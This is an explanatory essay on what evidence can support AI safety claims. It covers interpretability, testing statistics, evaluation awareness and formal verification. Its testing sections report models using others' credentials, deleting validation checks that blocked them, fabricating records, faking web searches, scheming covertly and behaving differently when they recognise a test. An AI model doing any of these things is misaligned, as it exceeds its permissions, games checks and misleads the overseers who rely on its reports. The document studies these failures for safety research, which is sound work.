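# Hand-specified and learned knowledge as grounds for verifying the safety of AI systems

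## What kinds of knowledge can a safety claim rest on?

To claim that an AI system is safe is to claim that it will not cause certain harms in a given use. Such a claim can rest on hand-specified or learned knowledge. Hand-specified knowledge is what people state explicitly, as a rule, a formal specification or a model of the system's environment. People get learned knowledge from data, by running tests and counting failures or by training a detector on examples. Engineers who certify aircraft and medical devices use both kinds.

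Most AI systems that now raise safety questions are neural networks, and nobody designs the weights that determine a neural network's behaviour. This makes it harder to say what safety claims hand-specified or learned knowledge can support.

### How a network comes to hold weights that nobody wrote

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a factor called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to later neurons.

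Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out how developers arrive at the weights. The developers choose an architecture, which settles how many neurons there are and how they connect. This fixes a whole family of functions f_w, one for every possible setting w of the weights. They give the weights starting values and collect n training examples, each an input x with its correct output y. They also choose a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction falls from the correct output; the squared difference (y − f_w(x))² is a common choice. The aim is to find the weights with the lowest average loss:

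R(w) = (1/n) · Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A learning algorithm approaches this minimum in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇R(w), which measures how the average loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η∇R(w), where η is the step size. After many steps, the developers evaluate the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. They put the network to use if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

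For the language models behind chat assistants, x is a stretch of text, y is the fragment that comes next, and there are billions of weights. People chose the architecture, the data, the loss and the step size, but none of the final weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind a system's capabilities, and almost never do.

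In conventional software, each line carries out a step that somebody had in mind. A programmer who wants to close a quotation in computer code with the right mark writes one line that stores the opening mark and another that prints it again. A colleague can read those lines, and a verifier, which is a procedure that checks a system against a specification and reports how strong the resulting guarantee is, can check them. Even simple programs can be hard to verify, but the verifier at least starts from a design. A network that has learned to close quotations contains no such lines.

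A similar loss occurs in statistical work. A scientist studying brain scans can choose variables such as cortical thickness, calculate them from the raw images and defend each choice by the standards of the discipline. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that when a deep network takes over this modelling work, a colleague can no longer follow the reasoning behind it.

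### Opaque, with every number on view

Philosophers call such networks opaque because the numbers in them lack meaning, even though anyone with the file can print them all out. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is "fully transparent" in the mathematical sense. In a linear regression that predicts blood pressure, the coefficient on age is the change in predicted pressure for each extra year of life, but a weight in the middle of a network has no such interpretation.

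Duede uses two terms from the philosopher Kathleen Creel to describe what trained networks generally lack. A model has algorithmic transparency if people can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs, and structural transparency if they can see how its parts carry out those rules. Sharkey and colleagues recount how early researchers found single neurons that respond to several kinds of input, after hoping that each neuron might stand for one recognisable thing.

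*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training process as transparent, because the update rule is known and simple, and locates the opacity in the finished network. Stein and Raidl think training is less transparent than that. They compare it with complex systems in nature: a small difference in the starting weights can grow into a large one, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the path changes with the data. Researchers with full access to the process still struggle to explain much of what happens in it, such as grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Both positions can be right, since a rule can be easy to understand even when the effects of applying it a million times are not. On either view, a safety claim cannot rest on the training recipe alone, because a developer cannot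 work out from it what the network will do.

A model can also be opaque for the more ordinary reason that access to it is restricted. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this from opacity that comes from the nature of the model. A company that keeps its model's weights secret could end the first kind of opacity by sharing them, but the recipient would still face the second.

An opaque network can still be a source of knowledge. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other. Its accuracy was about 0.78, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and they used it to find the three geometric quantities that mattered most. They then used these quantities to form a conjecture, and its proof does not depend on the network. Duede argues that opacity becomes a problem when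 people treat a network's output as a finding or a decision in its own right. A chat assistant's answer goes straight to the user, so its opacity is a problem unless something else checks the answer first.

### Where knowledge comes from and what it is about

Hand-specified and learned knowledge differ in origin. Knowledge also differs in what it is about. Behavioural evidence concerns only a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic evidence comes from its weights and activations and concerns how it computes the outputs. Knowledge of either kind can be hand-specified or learned, so there are four combinations.

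| | Hand-specified: people state it | Learned: data supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| **About the inside** | A circuit that people have worked out and described | A trained probe |
| **About outward behaviour** | A formal rule for outputs | A failure rate estimated from tests |

A circuit is a part of a network that is claimed to carry out a particular computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has an unusually clear one. The researchers trained language models while forcing most of the weights to zero, then pruned a model to the smallest part that could still close a Python string with the correct mark. That part uses five channels of the model's main data stream, two neurons and a single attention operation, the device by which such models carry information from one place in a text to another. It works in four steps:

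1. Single and double quotation marks go into separate channels.
2. An early layer turns these into one signal for "any quotation mark" and another for its type.
3. The attention operation skips the words in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The network learned this mechanism and a pruning procedure located it, but people wrote the four-step account, and other people can check it. Such accounts are scarce. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the source of this example, reports that keeping weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

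A probe also examines a network's internals, but it requires far less human understanding of them. It is a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations, usually by computing σ(v·h + b), where h is the list of activations at some layer and σ converts the result to a probability. People choose the property and supply labelled examples, and training determines v and b. Nobody has to know why that particular v works. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

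A formal output rule has the form "for every permitted input x, the output f(x) lies in the set S". Robotics has many such rules, such as the requirement that a controller keep a machine inside a safe region. The rule doesn't specify how the system computes its output, though a verifier may well have to analyze the weights to prove that the system satisfies it. The estimated failure rate is the most familiar of the four kinds of knowledge. Testers give the system inputs, judge the outputs and report the share that went wrong.

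The distinction between interpretability and testing is separate from the one between hand-specified and learned knowledge. The table shows this, and current interpretability tools are stronger evidence for it, because probes, sparse autoencoders and replacement networks are all trained. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations down into features, meaning patterns taken to stand for something such as a topic. Barez and colleagues note that they extract millions of features and that researchers often have another language model write the descriptions. Replacement networks imitate part of a model in a more readable form. A safety claim that cites any of these tools rests on learned knowledge about the inside of the model, and as with anything learned, the tool may fail on inputs unlike its training data.

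### What the evaluator can reach

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" describe an evaluator's access to a system. This field mostly follows the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also see the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers arrangements in between, and outside-the-box access covers source code, training data and documentation.

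The meanings of "white-box" and "grey-box" vary, so it helps to check how each source defines them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating incidents, counts training data as part of white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to deployment logs without the weights. The distinction often makes little practical difference to outsiders, who, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), frequently get only black-box access.

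Casper and colleagues liken black-box evaluation to judging software without reading its source code. The comparison correctly describes what the evaluator lacks, but it overstates what white-box access provides, since weights can't be read the way source code can. Black-box evaluation also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that its results hold whatever the system's inner workings are, and that they are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. But sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of inputs, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes.

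The kind of access someone has to a model does not always match the kind of evidence they get from it. For example, an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to search for an input that elicits a forbidden answer. The search uses the model's internals, but it produces an input and an output, which are behavioural evidence.

### Proof, bound, estimate and argument

Some grounds also support a conclusion more firmly than others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for quantitative guarantees, ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests at level 1 and sound bounds at level 9.

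A proof establishes that the system meets its specification for all inputs, given the assumptions. If the specification concerns effects in the world, the assumptions include a world model, which is a mathematical description of how outputs affect the surroundings and may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee in a simple case. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proven safe under the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

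A sound bound is certain to hold under its stated assumptions, though it may be loose. Suppose two detectors screen requests for malicious intent, and each misses at most one malicious request in a thousand. If their misses are independent, at most one malicious request in a million gets past both. But if the same disguise fools both, their misses are not independent, and the only certain bound is one in a thousand, the same as for a single detector.

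A statistical estimate comes from a sample, so it may be wrong by chance even when every assumption holds. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching the customary 95% confidence would take roughly three million miles without a failure, on roads like those where people will use the car. Some estimates instead come from a calculation that approaches the right value as computing time grows, but they may still be off at any given moment.

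An informal argument gives reasons but no numbers, for example, "We removed laboratory protocols from the training data, so the model cannot know them." This may be true, but the model may be able to piece the protocols together from textbooks.

### One claim, three methods

One example of a safety claim is that an assistant never gives instructions for growing a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

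Testing would estimate how often the assistant gives such instructions when people ask for them, openly or in disguise. It requires a set of requests that resembles what real users and attackers will send, and judges who can recognise a workable protocol. Even then, as Barez and colleagues note, tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

Interpretability would explain where the model stores the relevant knowledge and what makes it refuse, and perhaps provide a warning when that knowledge becomes active. It first requires features that track the knowledge faithfully and some reason to think that no other route through the network leads to the same answer.

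Formal verification would prove that a chatbot never gives instructions for growing a pathogen, whatever the input. The proof would first need a precise statement of which texts count as such instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world. They regard a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a far easier target. Its output is a sequence of bases, and people can list the forbidden sequences.

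## What can behavioural testing establish?

Testing is the most common ground for safety claims about AI systems, largely because it doesn't require understanding the network. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) describes test results as the main evidence behind safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How far a result supports a claim about real use depends on how the testers chose their inputs, how many they tried, and whether the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

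### Four ways of looking for failures

A fixed test set gives every model the same inputs, so testers can compare models directly and notice when an update makes something worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such sets as one of the company's three approaches. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on that post, OpenAI considers them vulnerable to models that reason about how graders will mark their answers. Fixed sets also become less reliable over time, because later models may have trained on questions that circulated online.

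Randomised templates make test cases harder to memorise. Testers write a pattern with gaps, such as a job application with spaces for the name and the years of experience, and a program fills the gaps at random. The testers know which distribution their inputs come from, and they can vary the content of one gap while holding the others fixed to see what difference it makes. But a template covers only the kinds of variation that its author thought of.

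In an automated search, one model writes prompts that might cause a failure, the model under test answers them, and a grader, usually another model, marks the answers. Many searches then concentrate on the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power for this work. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, deleting validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

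In human red-teaming, people try to make the model fail. They are slower than a program, but a biologist can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, and an experienced attacker may think of an approach that no automated search would try. Outsiders can find the results hard to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi was uneasy about the statement in Google's documentation for that model that red-team results had "satisfied required launch thresholds".

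A search for failures, whether by people or by programs, shifts the inputs towards those that cause trouble (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). The share of failures it finds therefore does not show how common failures are in any ordinary population of prompts.

### What a clean run is worth

To estimate a rate, testers have to draw inputs at random. Suppose they run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the customary 95% confidence, the testers rule out every rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

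p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes this bound close to 3/n for all but very small n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is at most | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | about 1,000 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Most tests therefore belong near the top of the table. Even after three million clean trials, the bound still allows up to a thousand failures in a billion uses. That many failures may be tolerable for rude replies, but not for working instructions for making a pathogen.

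The bound applies to one fixed model, so if developers find a failure and retrain, the count of tests starts again. It also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) observes that graders often need a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may produce reasoning that is harder to read.

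Testing can establish more about properties that decompose, meaning that the property of the whole system is an average over separate inputs. To measure bias in screening job applications, for example, testers can generate 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, record how the model's decision differs within each pair, and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average for applications from the same templates is then within 2.7 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. A few odd pairs hardly affect this result, whereas a single reply containing pathogen instructions would disprove a claim that a model never gives them.

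### When use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. A model's overall failure rate is the sum of D(x)·p(x) over all inputs x, where D(x) is how often x comes up and p(x) is the chance that the model fails on it. Test results give this sum only for the D that the testers used.

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in ten million test inputs. Three million trials then have about a 74% chance of producing no failures. If the same kind of request makes up one in ten thousand inputs after release, a billion uses produce 100,000 failures, a hundred times as many as the bound allowed.

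The distribution changes during deployment because attackers adapt their prompts to the model and users try it in new settings as its capabilities grow. Williams and colleagues also cite world events, new tools and seasonal habits. When they tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over time, rates often varied more during one model's deployment than at the switch to the next model. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, which makes the comparison less certain.

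One way to narrow the gap is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates.

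Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, collected because they had caused failures before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For that content, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations. The method was less good at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

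The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to changes in what users asked. A realistic test therefore has to reproduce a model's tools and environment as well as its prompts.

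Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of showing up in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, try to get more information from each test prompt by sampling many replies to it. A single reply shows only whether the unwanted behaviour occurred that time, but many replies let testers estimate its probability, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

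Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger deployments contain more extreme ones. The method forecasts how extreme they will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
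4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the highest score to expect among n prompts.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, makes the straight line plausible but does not guarantee it. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten.

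This forecast reaches further than the 3/n bound but lacks its certainty. The bound holds however the risk is distributed among prompts, whereas the forecast fails if the trend stops being linear beyond the last test prompt. An unlucky sample can also skew the line, because it is fitted to only ten points. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, because checking a longer forecast would have taken millions or billions of queries. They also drew their test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so the results do not show how well the method works when use changes.

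Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They score replies by severity, for example by length when the failure is an overlong reply. If each round keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates variations that are at least as bad, the prompts remaining after five rounds represent one in 100,000 of the original distribution. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives a probability, which ordinary red-teaming does not provide. The researchers needed as few as 200 queries and tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

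They draw their prompts from an artificial distribution built from a second model's representation of words, and describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The method also works only for faults that come in degrees. If a model behaves perfectly until one particular phrase appears, every prompt without that phrase scores the same, so the scores can't guide the search towards it.

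Collecting examples of rare behaviour is difficult too. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic samples of it efficiently. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has enough examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. This baseline works only if ordinary sampling can find the behaviour. Other researchers calculate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's weights, without sampling.

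### Models that a test cannot tell apart

More trials sharpen an estimate, but they cannot separate two models that behave identically wherever the testers look. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem about what tests can reveal of a model's underlying aims or rules. It has three assumptions:

- The test protocol observes only a finite set of possible interactions.
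- A model's replies may depend on cues that go along with being in a test.
- Two possible models reply in the same way throughout the interactions that the protocol observes, but differ in some others.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can establish which of the two models the testers have. The proof follows from how likely each transcript is. For any given set of cues,

P(transcript) = Π P(message i | transcript so far) · P(reply i | transcript so far)

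The protocol determines the evaluator's messages, so their probabilities are the same for both models. The probabilities of the replies are the same by assumption. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, and averaging over the possible cues does not change this. Any score that an analyst computes from the transcripts also has the same distribution for both models, however many times the protocol is run.

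The third assumption, that the troublesome pair exists, already contains most of the conclusion. Such pairs plausibly exist among all possible settings of a large network's weights, but the theorem gives no probability that training will produce the worse member of a pair. Someone with good evidence that training favours models that generalise consistently can still learn something from a clean test result. Software testers are in a similar position, because a finite set of runs proves nothing about the parts of a program that never ran.

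Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can expose violations, measure how well a model copes with known variations and bound its behaviour within the protocol. A new protocol can also distinguish the two models if it includes interactions where they differ. Researchers disagree about whether this limit on behavioural testing means that safety claims need mechanistic evidence.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

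Current models can often pick up the cues that the theorem allows for and recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Evaluation Differential* that the term need not imply awareness in any philosophical sense.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. Li and colleagues show a model a transcript and ask up to five questions about whether it came from a test or from real use. They score each transcript by its share of "test" answers, then compute the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

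Li and colleagues also found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, which makes the second look less aware than it is. Scores also depend on the choice of real conversations, and which model wrote them accounted for about 11% of the variation. Every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude's as more natural than GPT's or Gemini's.

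Recognising a test can be much easier than these averages suggest. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from each type of traditional test and 5.38% of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a strong argument for testing with replayed conversations.

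A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. To see whether it does, researchers read the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. In its talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls an early model that remarked on a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of an experimental OpenAI training run.

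A model's written remarks give only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it may do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models showed no sign of recognising an honesty test in at least 93.9% of their outputs. Researchers can look for unspoken recognition in a model's activations. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found signs of it in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

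The newest system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, mostly show further increases in evaluation awareness. Anthropic describes spoken evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from an automated audit. The investigator linked a concrete choice by the model to its recognition of a test in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

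thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more of it than earlier Gemini models, according to thezvi, though its effect on the results is unclear. The trend is not confined to American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost none to near the American level within months. The companies measure different things, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

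### How much awareness changes the results

Readers cannot correct a model's test score if they know only how often the model recognises a test. They also need to know how that awareness changed its behaviour, and in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of either.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity for this purpose. The evaluation differential is

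ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the average score for some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is the average for the same tasks under conditions like those of ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

Averaging a model's scores across tests and ordinary use hides any difference between the two. A model that scores 1 in tests and 0 in use has the same average as one that scores 0.5 in both. Evaluators therefore have to sample the two conditions separately, which may be impossible when a task has no counterpart in ordinary use, as in many tests of extreme behaviour. Anthropic decided not to report full results from scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5's output so often included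 remarks that they looked like tests (Willison, 2025).

Evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can make it look safer than it is. OpenAI trained two models to reason about a rule against scheming, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in one and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The company cautioned that the models' greater awareness of tests might have confounded the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that, in the same project, suppressing the models' reasoning about their situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about evaluation reduced it.

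Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models on safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

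An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the test moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The tests only approximately matched real situations, and the sample was small, with six models from one company. Still, the study shows that evaluators cannot assume a model always behaves better when it recognises a test.

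Making tests more realistic limits how differently a model can act in tests and in real use. Santos-Grueiro proves that, if the two settings are equally likely beforehand, the distributions of the model's actions in them can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the model's surroundings give about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The detection rates that Williams and colleagues found for traditional tests imply that I is roughly 0.56 or more. The bound then exceeds 100 percentage points, so it places no limit on the difference.

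Some conclusions hold even if a model recognises every test. A model that produces a working exploit or a usable laboratory protocol has the capability to do so. Similarly, a model that shows a fault in a test has that fault, although we can't tell from one example how often it will occur in use. If there is good reason to think that a test makes a failure more likely than ordinary use does, the failure rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in use, apart from sampling error.

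## Can people write down what safe means and how the world works?

Passing tests does not show what a system will do with inputs that the testers never tried. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to address this with a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI, which relies on hand-specified knowledge. People would state which effects are acceptable and how the world responds to the system's actions, and the system would need a proof or a quantitative bound showing that its effects stay acceptable.

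### A guarantee without understanding the AI

The proposal has three components. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns what could happen next. It can return several probability distributions, so people don't have to choose one when they are uncertain. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy π, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. The number might be the probability that the policy causes no collision. The verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range, for example above 0.999999. Ideally, society would decide the acceptable risk by collective deliberation.

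None of this requires anyone to understand the AI. The verifier can examine the whole policy or check each output before it takes effect. In the second case, the AI might propose a plan with a proof that the plan is safe. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people only need to understand the checker.

One of the paper's examples is a language model that translates old software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes which inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. The language model can remain a black box, because the proof concerns only the program it writes.

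### Models of the world, from none to physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that scientists have written |
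| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by a machine, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None: the specification holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At level 0 this is because nobody has stated the assumptions, whereas a level 5 guarantee needs none because it holds whatever the world does. Such a guarantee can be a rule about outputs alone, for example that a program never prints a stored password.

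A level 1 simulator is learned knowledge. It may predict familiar situations well but make wrong predictions with high confidence in new ones, and nobody can read it to find out where. The causal models at levels 2 and 3 specify what influences what, so an epidemiologist can dispute the effect of closing schools in a model of an outbreak.

At level 4, a "sound abstraction" is a model that may be less detailed than the physics but must allow for every physically possible outcome. For example, a model of a car's brakes that gives a stopping distance of 30 to 45 metres is sound if the car never stops outside that range, even though the model does not predict the exact distance.

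Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. For systems that deal with economies, ecosystems or the general public, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that people will need machine learning to produce the model. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read. A Bayesian learner could instead keep a probability P(T | D) for each theory T, given the data D, so that its predictions are less certain where the data do not settle which theory is right. Calculating these probabilities exactly usually takes too much computation, but approximations improve with more computing.

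People are especially hard to model, so the proposal allows the model to list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requires the verifier to check the specification for each possibility. For example, a model for a household robot could allow for a person stepping in any direction at up to two metres per second. This keeps the model readable and requires few assumptions about human psychology. However, a robot that must be safe whatever anyone does may be too cautious to work in a busy kitchen.

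### How errors in the model add up

Errors in the world model weaken a safety proof more the longer the system runs. Let ε be the highest probability that the model goes wrong at any one of the n steps, given that it was right at all earlier steps. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the bound given earlier. If the model is right throughout, a policy that is safe in the model is also safe in reality, so the policy is safe in reality with at least that probability.

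| Error per step (ε) | Bound after 1,000 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.00001 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

A system that makes one decision per second completes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. If its model errs on average once in 10,000 steps, the proof guarantees safety over that time with a probability of only 0.368.

If people know only that each step, taken by itself, has an error probability of at most ε, errors at different steps may be related in any way. They can then be certain only that the probability of no errors in n steps is at least 1 − nε. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.9 after 1,000 steps, but it falls to 0 after 10,000 and no longer guarantees anything.

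The true probability of safety may be much higher than these bounds, because many errors in a model do no harm. But ε has to hold in the situations the policy brings about, and a policy may look good in the model because it leads to situations the model gets wrong. An error rate measured under an older policy can therefore be too low for a new one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by deploying a system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. Monitors would also check for observations that do not fit the world model. Switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so the system needs a simpler backup that can stop the car safely.

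### What a specification can contain

Specifications have a scale of their own:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | A logical rule that relies on learned components for some concepts |
| 5 | A rule made of parts that an AI wrote and people audited |
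| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want, in every context |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for robots, drones and the software in medical devices. A rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to formalise, because harm depends on countless facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That rule requires less knowledge of the world, but to apply it, a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network.

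### A written rule with learned concepts

Level 4 combines hand-specified and learned knowledge in a single rule. Suppose the designers of a self-driving car require the following for every moment t and every object i:

if Pedestrian(i, t), then distance(i, t) ≥ 2 metres

People can choose how far a car must stay from pedestrians and write that as a rule, but nobody has managed to write a formula that picks out pedestrians from camera images. Engineers instead train a neural network to do this, using labelled pictures. The rule looks exact, and a verifier can reason about it, but what counts as a pedestrian depends on what the network has learned. If the network fails to recognise someone pushing a bicycle, the car can obey the rule and still hit that person.

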